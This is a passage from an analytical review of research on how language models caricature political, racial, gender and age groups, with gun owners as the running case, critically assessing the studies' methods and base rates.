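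Comparing two questions is more informative. On the scale from liberal to conservative, 6 is both the most common answer among Republicans and the most representative one. On defence spending, their most common answer is 4, but the most representative is still 6. As the theory predicts, both models made larger errors on defence. GPT-3.5 placed Republicans 2.0 points too high on defence and 0.9 too high on ideology, while GPT-4 placed them 1.4 and 0.9 points too high. Two questions are too few to establish the mechanism.

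The real gap may also be a bad benchmark for these predictions. The models placed "the Republican Party", which could mean its politicians or its platform, while the survey averages describe ordinary supporters. This does not explain why the models exaggerated more than people did, because people answered the same question about the party. But the ANES file covers 1948 to 2020, and the averages apparently pool decades in which the parties were often closer together than they are now. A model that correctly described today's parties would then seem to exaggerate, and people who answered in the 1980s would have an unfair advantage over it.

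### Corrective prompts

People who learn that they are relying on representative traits can often correct themselves, so Jeoung and colleagues tried three prompts that might have the same effect on models. In the awareness prompt, they explained the bias before asking the question. In the feedback prompt, they showed the model its first answer with the same explanation and asked it to revise the answer. In the reasoning prompt, they asked the model to give reasons for its answer.

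The researchers measured the effect with a score called κ (kappa). They found the answer that most distinguished Republicans from Democrats in the model's output, calculated its representativeness ratio in that output, and divided the ratio by the share of real Republicans who give that answer. On the ANES questions, GPT-4's κ fell from 115 to 27 with the awareness prompt, 33 with the reasoning prompt and 25 with the feedback prompt, compared with 18 for the survey itself. Across models, the reasoning prompt did best on the ANES questions and the feedback prompt did best on the moral questionnaire. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 72B started below the survey's κ on both sets of questions and changed much less.

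These improvements may not be real, because κ depends on how many answers the researchers collected. To avoid dividing by zero, they added one to the count of every answer. If a model answers 6 for Republicans 20 times and never for Democrats, the ratio of the two counts is (20 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 21. If it answers 6 for Republicans only five times and never for Democrats, the ratio is (5 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 6. On the scale from liberal to conservative, 37 percent of real Republicans chose 6, so κ would be 21/0.37 = 57 in the first case and 6/0.37 = 16 in the second.

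Those are GPT-4's scores on that question without a corrective prompt and with the awareness or reasoning prompt. Its κ also fell by a factor of exactly 3.5 (21/6) with the awareness prompt on legal rights, government services and health insurance. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4 gave the same answer every time and that the researchers collected 20 answers without the prompts but only five with them. To test whether the prompts work, researchers would need to compare the predicted averages with and without them, using equal numbers of answers.

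### Which ideology models attach to other groups

Models also assume a political outlook when the prompt does not mention a party. In *Demographic Biases in Political Ideology Attribution by Vision-Language Models*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) placed computer-generated faces on the same political advertisement and asked GPT-4o mini for the candidate's ideology. The advertisement asked for support and offered a free window sticker, but contained no policies.

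The model labeled 59 percent of Black candidates liberal or very liberal and none conservative, compared with 30 percent and 3 percent of white candidates. It also labeled 58 percent of women liberal, compared with 31 percent of men. Faces that looked more typical of their racial group did not produce stronger effects, so the model seems to have responded to the racial category itself.

No survey exists of these imaginary candidates, but some real Black Americans are conservative, and a model that never guesses "conservative" leaves them out. The low figure for white candidates also shows a general liberal tilt. The same model made nearly everyone liberal when Wang and colleagues gave it only first names. The difference between groups is therefore better evidence of the model's stereotypes than the share of liberals in any one group.

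Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025), in *The Hidden Bias*, measured such differences in eight models with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social scale. They scored both scales from −1 (left or libertarian) to 1 (right or authoritarian). Each model answered first without a persona prompt and then with one, and the researchers treated the change as an explicit stereotype. Gemini-2.0-flash moved 0.61 to the right on the economic scale when it answered as a white person, while Llama-4 did not move on that scale for any ethnic group.

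To find implicit stereotypes, the researchers gave the models the questionnaire in other languages. Gemini-2.0-flash hardly changed its answers when told in English to be a French speaker, but when it answered in French, its scores moved 0.24 to the right economically and 0.22 towards the authoritarian end. GPT-4.1-mini's economic score moved by 0.26 with a Czech-speaking persona and by 0.49 with the questionnaire in Czech.

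The language effect is real, but it may not be a stereotype. A model may answer differently in Czech because its Czech training text expresses different opinions or because the translation changes a question slightly, and neither requires any assumption about Czech speakers. Löhr and colleagues also compare each model only with itself, so their results cannot show whether a stereotype is accurate or exaggerated.

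### Simulated friends and connected opinions

Models' assumptions about parties also affect whom simulated people befriend. Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues (2026), in *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure*, gave five models the profiles of 100 ANES respondents and had each simulated person choose friends from the others. The real respondents had reported how many of their friends and family were Democrats and how many were Republicans, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

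Llama-3.1 8B, Llama-3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B separated the parties too much, and the 70B model's figures were often more than a point off. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B mainly gave people, including Republicans, too few Republican contacts. A network could also have a plausible number of ties and clusters overall and still give individuals the wrong mix of contacts.

Some of the excess separation may come from the comparison, because the survey question covered relatives as well as friends, and people don't choose their relatives. The content of the profiles also matters. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* removed a few openly partisan statements from them, which restored many ties across party lines.

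Models also connect a person's opinions too tightly. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 questions about attitudes. Simulated people's answers to some questions predicted their other answers much better than real people's did. Chen and colleagues similarly found that political views explain far more of the variation in models' answers than in people's. A simulated gun owner who opposes one restriction would probably oppose the rest. But 43 percent of real owners support a ban on assault-style weapons and 68 percent want more places to allow concealed guns, so at least 11 percent hold both views.

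### Caricatures of the right and of the left

The most direct evidence that models caricature the right more than the left comes from *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025). In the study, six models imitated 1,186 real users of X during the 2024 presidential election and replied to the same posts as those users. When the models had a user's biography and earlier posts, they overused partisan hashtags, emojis and hostile language. The paper reports that the models exaggerated both sides but consistently caricatured right-leaning users more. CoMPosT, which also scored free text, gave simulated Republicans on Twitter higher exaggeration scores than simulated Democrats.

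These results may not describe the models' priors about Republicans. When the prompt gave only a user's political leaning, most models made Republicans less consistently partisan than the real users. DeepSeek's replies for Republicans, for example, leaned Republican about 45 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent when the prompt gave the users' biographies and earlier posts instead of their leaning. The caricature appeared when a model elaborated on a particular person's posts. The users were also unusually political, since the study included only people with at least 50 earlier posts in a collection about the election.

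Results from survey questions are mixed. In Jeoung and colleagues' study, GPT-4 exaggerated Democrats more, placing them about 1.4 points too far left and Republicans about 0.5 too far right. GPT-3.5 exaggerated Republicans more, by an average of 1.5 points against 1.0 for Democrats on the seven-point questions. In *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3 were less accurate for Republicans' opinions on abortion, while Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o were less accurate for Democrats'. Lower accuracy may have causes other than caricature, but these results give no sign that every model is less accurate about the right.

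*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) found that seven models responded more strongly to instructions to be right-wing and authoritarian than to be left-wing and libertarian. This difference could simply reflect the models' starting positions. In Löhr and colleagues' test, Llama-3.3 had a default economic score of −0.917, so it could move only 0.083 further left. It moved that full distance when it answered as a woman or a non-binary person, so the test could not have measured a stronger left-wing stereotype. Similarly, in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, the models that leaned furthest left by default tended to shift furthest right when the questioner was a conservative Republican.

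Whether Democrats or Republicans misjudge the other party more depends on the measure. Ahler and Sood report that Democrats overstated the shares of the Republican groups by 515 percent, while Republicans overstated those of the Democratic groups by 306 percent. In percentage points, however, Republicans were further off, overestimating by 29 points on average compared with 21 for Democrats. The percentages make Democrats look worse because so few Republicans are rich that even a small overestimate in percentage points is many times the true share. A study of models could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same answers, depending on which measure it used.

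There is fairly good evidence that models from 2025 or earlier caricature the right more than the left when they write social media posts. The evidence is weak that models do this when asked directly what Democrats and Republicans believe.

### Gun owners

No published study appears to have asked a model to describe gun owners or to answer Pew's gun questions as one of them. The closest experiments use Pew's questions but describe someone from a different group. One prompt in *On the steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas* (2023) describes a divorced white Catholic woman over 65, a moderate Democrat in the Midwest, and includes a question about how often she goes to gun shows. Other questions cover whether the person has ever owned a gun and how important being a gun owner is to their identity.

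*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Opinions through Persona Selection* (2023) gives the example of a very conservative Southern man over 65 and some of his views on gun violence. Hwang and colleagues include a question about how important it is for gun owners without children at home to take safety courses. In both cases, the model predicts an answer from a person's demographics or earlier opinions. Its accuracy may measure how well it predicts the opinions of elderly Southern conservatives, many of whom do not own guns.

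Researchers could still use this kind of experiment to study gun owners indirectly, by giving a model profiles of a representative sample of adults, asking whether each person owns a gun, and looking at the people for whom it answers yes. If the parties were equally large and the model said yes for 80 percent of Republicans and 5 percent of Democrats, 94 percent of the people it identified as gun owners would be Republicans (80/85), compared with 69 percent based on Pew's survey.

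The party results suggest how large a caricature of gun owners could be. If GPT-4 exaggerated the difference between owners and non-owners as much as it exaggerated Republicans (γ = 0.89), it would put owners' support for a ban on assault-style weapons at 43 − 0.89 × 34 = 13 percent. This is an extrapolation, and a model might exaggerate less for gun owners, because pollsters have asked them about these policies for years and it may have learned the published figures.

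### The complaint from gun-rights groups

Gun-rights groups complain about chatbots' answers on gun policy rather than how they portray gun owners. NRA-ILA's *Bias Against Guns Spreads to AI* (2024), from the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, reports a test by the Crime Prevention Research Center, gun researcher John Lott's organisation. The center asked 20 chatbots 16 questions about crime and gun control and scored their answers from 0 (most liberal) to 4 (most conservative). The average was 0.83 on whether background checks for private gun sales save lives, 1.33 on whether laws that allow concealed handguns reduce violent crime, and 1.44 on whether bans on assault weapons save lives. Only the answers on gun buybacks averaged above the midpoint, at 2.22.

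The chatbots gave their own answers about whether policies work, and none of the questions asked what gun owners are like or what they think. Another weakness is that the scoring treats the middle of the scale as neutral, whatever the evidence on a policy shows.

More recent chatbots still lean left in their own answers. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a test in which 80 percent of GPT-5.5's responses contained only left-leaning arguments. The figure for Claude Opus 4.8 was 43 percent, and the rest of its responses presented both sides. These results give some support to the complaint about chatbots' opinions, although those opinions depend partly on who seems to be asking.

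A model's political lean could distort its picture of gun owners, but lean and distortion do not always occur together. Llama-3.3 was among the furthest left of the models that Löhr and colleagues tested, yet its answers changed very little for most personas. Its position did not move at all when it answered as a man, although it had plenty of room to move right.

### A direct test

A study could answer the question by asking several current models Pew's gun questions about gun owners, adults without guns, Republican owners and Democratic owners. Each model would state what percentage of each group gives each answer and, separately, answer as 500 simulated members of that group. With 500 independent answers, the margin of error for a share near 43 percent is about 4 points. The researchers would vary the wording and reverse the order of the options in half of the prompts. They would also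 have the models write short biographies of gun owners and of adults in general, to see which traits the models mention without being asked.

For example, 43 percent of gun owners support a ban on assault-style weapons, compared with 66 percent of all adults. A model that estimated owners' support at well below 43 percent would be caricaturing them, while one that estimated it at between 43 and 66 percent would be understating how much they differ from adults overall. If a model gave the correct figure of 43 percent but only 5 percent of the owners it simulated supported the ban, its simulations would not match its own estimate.

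Separate answers for each party would help to locate the error in a model's overall estimate. A ban on high-capacity magazines has the support of 31 percent of Republican owners, 73 percent of Democratic owners and 45 percent of owners overall. A model with the correct figures for both parties would still put overall support at 33 percent if it put the Republican share of owners at 95 percent (0.95 × 31 + 0.05 × 73). A model with the correct party shares would also arrive at 33 percent if it put support among Republican owners at only 15 percent (0.69 × 15 + 0.31 × 73). Only the separate answers would distinguish the first error, about who owns guns, from the second, about what Republican owners think.

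The study should ask people the same questions, because both gun owners and non-owners underestimate owners' support for gun safety policies. A model that makes the same error might be repeating a popular belief, but a larger error would need another explanation. The study should also include new questions that gun owners answer only after the models have made their predictions, because a model could have memorized Pew's published figures.

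## Evidence on race, gender, age and other demographic groups

Researchers can check a model's picture of Democrats or Republicans against decades of opinion surveys. For other groups, they often ask questions that a survey percentage can't answer, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society today. They can then compare the model's answers with women's own.

### Members, outsiders and models

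Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, put this kind of question to 3,200 people in the United States and to four models. The study covered 16 groups defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some participants answered as themselves, while others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers instructed GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models, all from 2023, to speak from the perspective of a group member living in America. Each model and each set of participants gave 100 free-text answers per group and question.

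To detect misportrayal, the researchers converted the answers into embeddings. For each model answer, they found the most similar answer by a member and the most similar answer by an outsider. If the outsiders' answers are closer on average, the model describes the group as outsiders see it. They also used five other measures, so with four models they had 24 comparisons per group for each question. The table counts the comparisons in which the model was significantly closer to the outsiders. By chance, this would happen in about one comparison in 40.

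| | Life in American society (of 24) | Two political topics (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White people | 23 | 15 |
| People with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary people | 16 | 32 |

On the political topics, the models also misportrayed Generation Z (27 of 48) and women (26 of 48). When GPT-4 answered as a person with impaired vision on the topic of immigration, it focused on being unable to see the crowds at the border. The researchers found no misportrayal in more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message was toxic, where the groups' answers hardly differed.

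One proposed explanation is that training text rarely identifies the writer's group. The phrase "a blind person" usually appears in text about blind people, which sighted people are at least as likely to have written as blind people are. White people seldom mention their own race, so other people may write much of the text that does mention it. It is hard to predict from this how models would treat gun owners, because outsiders often write about them, but many owners also identify themselves as owners when they discuss guns online.

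The instruction could explain part of the result too. Members spoke for themselves, while the outsiders and the models had to imitate somebody, and anyone told to speak as a person with impaired vision may feel obliged to mention eyesight. Giving members the same instruction as the models could test this. The counts also do not measure how large the misportrayal is, and the six measures overlap because they use the same answers.

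### Which groups sound most alike

The same experiment found flattening within groups: every model gave less varied answers than the group's real members on nearly all of the four measures of variety. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three points of a five-point scale in 100 answers. That figure may be slightly unfair, because participants placed their own answers on the scale while GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers. The other three measures avoid this problem by comparing the texts directly.

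The models' non-binary speakers often complained that people ignored their pronouns. Real non-binary participants brought up complications that the models missed. One, for example, used both "he" and "they". Raising GPT-4's temperature did not solve the problem. At 1.4 it wrote gibberish, and it still scored below the human level on three of the four measures.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute the models' narrow range of answers to the penalty used in pre-training, which they argue favors the most likely answer. But a model minimizes that penalty by matching the frequencies in the text, not by narrowing them. More plausibly, the text varies less than people do, or later training narrows the range, as the researchers suggest for the two GPT models.

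Models' answers may also vary less than people's because researchers compare 100 different people with one prompt repeated 100 times. Zhao and colleagues, who collected the words that people and models associated with inkblots and abstract art, tested this by giving GPT-4o mini one participant's words for three images and having it predict that person's words for a fourth. The predictions varied more than when the model was given only the person's group, but still less than the participants' real answers. A lack of personal detail therefore explains some of the uniformity, at least in this small model, but not all of it.

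*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) compared the self-descriptions and social media profiles that five open models wrote for 15 combinations of race and gender. Non-binary people had the least varied self-descriptions and the most marked words. Middle Eastern and Hispanic people also had less varied descriptions and more marked words than other ethnic groups. Men's descriptions were among the most varied. Larger models did not simulate the groups better, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 outperformed Llama-3.3-70B.

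These results rank the groups but do not measure how far any description is from reality, because no real people wrote self-descriptions for comparison. The researchers instead apply a standard of equal treatment, assuming that self-descriptions should not differ by race or gender alone. For example, up to 10.5 percent of the Hispanic texts were not in English, compared with at most 0.8 percent for any other ethnic group. The researchers treat this as a stereotype of Hispanic people as permanent foreigners. But some Hispanic Americans do write their profiles in Spanish, and the study cannot show whether 10.5 percent is too many.

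### A default or a caricature

Wang, Brignac and colleagues compared the profiles that four models invented with the available base rates for politics and religion. When the prompt stated the person's race, gpt-4o-mini described 96 to 100 percent of each racial group as liberal. It also described all the men and women as liberal, along with 82 percent of Baby Boomers (born 1946 to 1964). Llama-3.1-70b described nearly everyone as liberal too, but it described all 50 of its Baby Boomers as conservative.

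GPT-4o-mini's error is mostly a general default that affects everyone the model invents. Llama's error with Baby Boomers is a caricature of one group, because it exaggerates a real difference: Baby Boomers are more conservative than younger people. To tell the two errors apart, researchers need to compare each group with the surveys and also compare the model's gap between groups with the real gap, as in this table of the share who are conservative.

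| | Baby Boomers | Millennials | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys (implied by the study's effect sizes) | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| gpt-4o-mini | 18% | 0% | 18 points |
| claude-3.5-sonnet | 90% | 0% | 90 points |

Gpt-4o-mini made both generations more than 20 points too liberal but got the gap between them almost right. Claude-3.5-sonnet made the gap more than five times too large. A strong default can also hide a caricature. Gpt-4o-mini's figure for conservative Millennials was already 0 percent, the lowest possible, so the table does not show how large a gap it would have produced without that limit.

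The study's two scores show the same contrast. The deviation score is the share of a model's percentages that differ significantly from the surveys. For politics, it was 0.889 for both gpt-4o-mini and Llama. The stereotype score measures the difference between the two most dissimilar groups by gender, by race and by age, then averages the three results. It ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), and was 0.039 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.350 for Llama. Age can contribute at most 0.333, so Llama's score probably comes almost entirely from its results for Baby Boomers.

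Another way to find a model's default is to include a prompt that doesn't specify the person's group. Command-r-plus made 20 percent of people of unspecified race conservative, compared with 60 percent of white people, 16 percent of Hispanic people, 2 percent of Asian people and no Black people. It therefore portrayed white people very differently from its default. The real gap between groups is harder to establish. The study's effect sizes imply that only 3 percent of Black Americans are conservative, which is suspiciously low, probably because the researchers drew on a Pew report about party affiliation. The figure may therefore be the share who are Republicans.

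The same model can have a default on one trait and a caricature on another. GPT-4o-mini distinguished little between groups in politics, but it portrayed 98 percent of Asian people as Buddhist. It also portrayed 2 percent of Baby Boomers and 100 percent of Millennials as gay, lesbian or bisexual, a gap of 98 points. The survey figures are about 7 and 21 percent, a gap of about 14 points.

The prompt may have contributed to the defaults. It required the models to state each person's politics and sexual orientation and listed the permitted answers, with "liberal" first. The researchers acknowledge that listing the options could lead a model to choose answers it otherwise would not have. The list is a weaker explanation for the differences between groups, since it was the same for all of them.

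### Names instead of labels

Several of these caricatures weaken when a name replaces the label. When the models received only first names typical of Baby Boomers, the conservative share fell from 100 to 2 percent for Llama and from 90 to 26 percent for Claude-3.5-sonnet. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found that when the prompt used a name such as Darnell Pierre, the models' answers as Black men and women were often closer to what members of those groups said. Llama-2's answers as Black men were among the exceptions, and names helped less for white people.

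*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* compared nine types of prompt and likewise found less stereotyping when prompts used names. An interview format had a similar effect. This prompt showed an interviewer asking about race and gender and the person answering, instead of telling the model that it was, for example, a Hispanic woman. Both approaches also brought the models' survey answers closer to those of real group members and reduced the differences in quality between groups.

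A label, unlike a name, makes the group the most important fact in the prompt. But a name may also fail to convey the group. If Llama did not infer a person's generation from the name, the 2 percent figure reflects only its liberal default, and its assumptions about Baby Boomers have not changed. Researchers should therefore check which group the model infers from a name before concluding that the name reduced a stereotype.

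Names can also suggest more than the group they are meant to represent. Wang, Brignac and colleagues chose the most ethnically distinctive baby names in New York City, and the four models portrayed between 72 and 82 percent of the people with "white" names as Jewish. Llama portrayed 24 percent of them as rabbis. This is probably because these names are common among the city's Orthodox Jews. If so, the models' responses were reasonable, and the experiment did not measure how they portray white Americans. Researchers studying gun owners would have to use the interview format, because no name signals that someone owns a gun.

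### Associations in invented stories

The studies above chose in advance which traits to examine. *StereoTales*, by Le Jeune and colleagues, instead identified traits from stories written by the models. Each prompt combined one of 79 characteristics, such as "rural" or "retired", with one of 36 situations, such as playing golf or going to jail, so each model wrote 2,844 stories in each language. The researchers found 1,580 associations in which one characteristic made another at least twice as common.

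Human raters considered about 15 percent of the associations harmful. Each of the 23 models produced 20 to 45 harmful associations and about 200 benign ones, and larger or more capable models did no better. Around a quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. All 23 models gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts unusually often, and 17 made characters who worked in agriculture politically conservative unusually often.

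About half of the harmful associations that a model produced appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. In English, the models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as having little education. They linked rural life with illiteracy almost only in languages the researchers connect with developing countries, but they linked office support jobs with women in all ten. A test in English alone would therefore miss many of a model's stereotypes.

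The raters thought that 26 of the 50 associations they found most harmful were frequent in reality and that 18 were not. There was no clear verdict on the other six. The raters considered the link between agriculture and conservatism harmful but frequent, and the links between Jewish people and finance and between progressives and childlessness harmful and not frequent.

These votes record popular beliefs, and they are a poor guide to the facts for other reasons too. The raters thought illiteracy was frequent among agricultural workers but not among people with low incomes. With only about eight votes per association, this could be chance. The question was also ambiguous. One rater could answer "no" because illiteracy is rare among poor people in Britain, where the raters lived, while another could answer "yes" because it is presumably still more common among the poor than among the rich.

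The threshold for an association does not measure exaggeration either. Pew found that 35 percent of gun owners and about 16 percent of all adults visit gun websites, so a model that matched these figures would exceed the threshold with a ratio of 2.2. If half of a model's characters were Republicans but 95 percent of its gun owners were, the ratio would be only 1.9, and the exaggeration would fall below the threshold. *StereoTales* is best read as a catalogue of what models associate with each group, and identifying an entry as a caricature still requires a base rate.

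### Do models exaggerate or invent?

According to the kernel-of-truth hypothesis, models' stereotypes exaggerate real differences. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is true of people's stereotypes, but that models invent differences. They call this "stereotype hallucination". Besides Republicans and Democrats, they compared four pairs of groups. The table shows how often GPT-4o mini could tell which group the words belonged to, where chance is 50 percent.

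| | People's own answers | People's predictions | GPT-4o mini answering as a member | GPT-4o mini's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men or women | 54% | 75% | 51% | 85% |
| Extroverts or introverts | 60% | 77% | 77% | 99.9% |
| City or country people | 51% | 75% | 56% | 95% |
| Morning or night people | 52% | 78% | 65% | 97% |

The argument also rests on the content of the answers. People's predictions were varied and stayed fairly close in meaning to what participants saw. GPT-4o mini's predictions formed tight, separate clusters, often far from both the human answers and the answers it gave as a group member. Llama-3.2-11B, the other model, showed the same pattern, but more weakly.

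The experiment is good evidence that these models invented differences, but weaker evidence that people only exaggerated them. City and country people gave almost the same answers about themselves, so there was hardly any difference to exaggerate. In Bordalo and colleagues' formula, a trait that is equally common in both groups has a ratio of 1, and beliefs about it stay correct however strong the distortion is. But people's predictions reached 75 percent. By this measure, they invented differences too, though less extreme ones than the models did.

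The experiment also encouraged people and models to invent differences, because the prompt given to both falsely stated that research had found significant differences between the two groups. This made it hard to give the correct answer, that the groups see much the same things. The classifier may also have added to the contrast. It is a language model with its own stereotypes, so it could easily recognise another model's stereotypes and overlook a real difference that it did not expect. With Llama as the classifier, the scores for predictions about men and women fell to 64 percent for people and 71 percent for GPT-4o mini, and were much closer together.

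A model may also repeat what people already believe, whether or not it is true. Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, asked 97 people and three models to rate, from 1 to 5, how society views seven groups on traits related to warmth and competence. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 largely reproduced the human pattern, in which women scored highest for warmth and men for competence. Gemini 1.5 Flash differed more. The models' ratings were more positive overall, averaging between 3 and 4, while people's averages ranged from 2 to 4.

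Agreement of this kind shows that a model has learned a popular belief, but it doesn't show that the belief is even partly true. There is no base rate for the warmth of bisexual people to check it against. The question also asked for society's view, so a correct answer had to report the stereotype. When the models wrote freely, however, they also portrayed bisexual and non-binary people more negatively and focused on their hardships. This fits the complaints about pronouns in the earlier experiment.

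The kernel-of-truth hypothesis fits the evidence well when differences between groups are real and widely discussed. Models overstated how conservative Baby Boomers are, but Baby Boomers are more conservative than Millennials. GPT-3.5 placed Republicans to the right of Democrats on all ten election-survey questions. The hypothesis fits poorly when groups hardly differ. Two examples are the inkblots and the 74-point gap between education levels in Sonnet's answers about government responsibility.

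A large simulated difference can also be an exaggeration of a small real one. If 51 percent of one group and 49 percent of another agree with a statement, a model that always gives each group's most likely answer can turn those figures into 100 and 0. To distinguish exaggeration from invention, researchers need many questions on which the real differences are small but well measured. A model that exaggerates will get the direction of the difference right on most of them, while one that invents differences will be right only about half the time.

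On current evidence, models' errors about gun owners' views on gun laws probably mostly exaggerate how much those views differ from other people's, because the differences are real and heavily reported.

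## Whether the prior follows the text or the world

Researchers often explain a model's caricatures by pointing to its training text, which contains caricatures too. The explanation rests on three premises:

1. Text about a group is not a representative sample of its members.
2. Language models learn the associations in their training text.
3. Where the text and the world differ, models follow the text.

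If all three are true, a model's prior about gun owners repeats the skew of the training text, whatever Pew finds. The third premise does not follow from the second, even though a model learns about gun owners only from text, because that text includes Pew's reports as well as crime stories and campaign speeches. A model that had learned all of these could still answer with the survey figure.

### Why text is not a sample

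One reason text differs from the world is reporting bias, people's tendency to leave ordinary things out of what they write. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) describes how this misleads programs that collect facts about the world by counting statements in text. For example, a gun owner who spends Saturday mowing his lawn does not make the news. He might if he coaches a winning school team, but the article will call him a coach and leave out that he owns a gun.

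Suppose an area has 1,000 gun owners, and local writers produce 790 passages that identify someone as a gun owner (both numbers are invented). Most owners who appear in the news do so in stories about crime or politics.

| | Owners | Passages per owner | Passages | Share of owners | Share of passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charged with a crime | 10 | 20 | 200 | 1% | 25% |
| Active in gun politics | 40 | 10 | 400 | 4% | 51% |
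| Everyone else | 950 | 0.2 | 190 | 95% | 24% |

Even if every passage were true, the text would still suggest that a quarter of gun owners are criminal suspects. It would misrepresent owners' opinions in the same way. If 5 percent of the activists and 45 percent of the other owners support a ban on assault-style weapons, then 43 percent of all owners support it, which matches Pew's survey. Crime reports rarely give a suspect's views on gun laws, so the text's picture of owners' opinions comes from the other 590 passages, where 18 percent of the owners support the ban.

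In general,

share of passages with trait *t* = P(t | G) × m(t) / Σ P(s | G) × m(s), summed over all the alternatives *s*

where m(t) is the number of passages per group member with the trait. This is the formula for stereotypes that Bordalo and colleagues proposed, with m(t) in place of R(t)^θ. If writers mention members more often when they have the traits that set the group apart, the text already contains a caricature, and a model that copied it perfectly would reproduce it.

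Unlike the original formula, this one can also reverse a real difference, because m(t) can take any value. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan (2025) found such reversals in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*. According to the US census, women in the production and service industries were older than men in every year examined, but in Google's images of people in those industries, the men were older.

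Their data on celebrities show how individually accurate ages can give an inaccurate picture of the workforce. In about 450,000 images from the film database IMDb, with ages taken from public biographies and dated photographs, the women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men. The census shows no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce as a whole.

The prior also depends on who writes the text. *Age and gender distortion* cites research suggesting that Reddit's users and Wikipedia's editors are disproportionately male. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) reviews a study that found the word "person" more closely associated with men than with women in online text. Governments write much of the text available in some languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media make up as much as 17.8 percent of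 web data in Uyghur.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) gives the best count of left- and right-leaning training text for American politics. They sampled documents from six datasets behind the open models OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used two language models to sort them into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. About 5 percent of the pre-training documents were left- or right-leaning. Left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 2.55 times as common as right-leaning ones in pre-training data, and 4.5 to 6.3 times as common in OLMo 3's post-training data.

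Most partisan text about gun owners may lean right even if the dataset as a whole leans left. The sample from Dolma 3, OLMo 3's main pre-training dataset, had 18,196 left-leaning and 10,260 right-leaning documents. Gun laws were a typical topic of the right-leaning documents, along with taxation, Christianity and law enforcement, while the left-leaning ones focused on topics such as minority rights and affordable housing. If gun laws were the subject of 0.5 percent of the left-leaning documents and 2 percent of the right-leaning ones (invented shares), there would be 91 left-leaning and 205 right-leaning documents about them, and 69 percent of the partisan documents on gun laws would lean right.

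The first premise is therefore well supported in general. But nobody seems to have measured how the training text portrays gun owners, so even the direction of the skew is partly a guess.

### From text to model

Pre-training rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its text, so the second premise is plausible from the start. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect inside models. For 25 kinds of fact, such as which city is a country's capital, they counted how often the two halves of each fact occurred together in the training text.

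They then tested how regularly the model encoded each kind of fact. If a simple linear formula describes the step from "Miles Davis" to "trumpet", researchers can use it to edit the model's internal activity so that the model names the guitar instead. The success rate of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often the two halves of a fact occurred together, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the first half alone. In OLMo-7B, the edits worked almost perfectly for kinds of fact whose halves had occurred together at least 1,000 times on average.

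"Gun owner" and "Republican" must pass that threshold easily. But Merullo and colleagues left stereotypes out, because "pilot" does not lead to "man" in the way that "France" leads to "Paris". Their result suggests that a model will encode a frequent association, but we can't infer from it whether the model will put the Republican share of gun owners at 69 or 95 percent.

Ceron and colleagues compared text and models on opinions, using eight policy issues such as migration, welfare and environmental protection. GPT-5.4 mini labelled each document as supporting or opposing a policy, and the stance of a dataset was

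(supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

With 300 documents in favour and 100 against, for example, the stance would be 0.5. To measure the models' stances, the researchers used 239 statements from European voting guides, such as one about free childcare. They varied the wording of each statement and collected 2,160 answers to it. The table shows how closely the stances of models and datasets matched across the eight issues.

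| Model | Dataset | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, base model | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |
| OLMo 3 after fine-tuning on example answers | Its fine-tuning data | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 after training on preferences | Its preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |

The average over all seven pairs in the study was 0.88, but five of them involve versions of OLMo 3, so it mostly reflects one model. The average for the first three rows of the table alone is 0.82. Pythia's result was not statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to its many invalid answers.

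The study covers only eight issues, so its intervals are wide, and Ceron and colleagues call their correlations "associative rather than causal". The text and the model could match because both resemble public opinion, and the study includes no survey on the same issues to rule this out.

The study shows that the models resemble online English text in general, but it cannot show that each model resembles the particular text it learned from. One way to test this would be to check whether each model matches its own training data better than another model's, but the datasets are too similar. The researchers chose models whose data did not overlap, yet the stances of the four pre-training datasets had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. If Falcon 2 matches RefinedWeb, it must therefore match Dolma 3 nearly as well.

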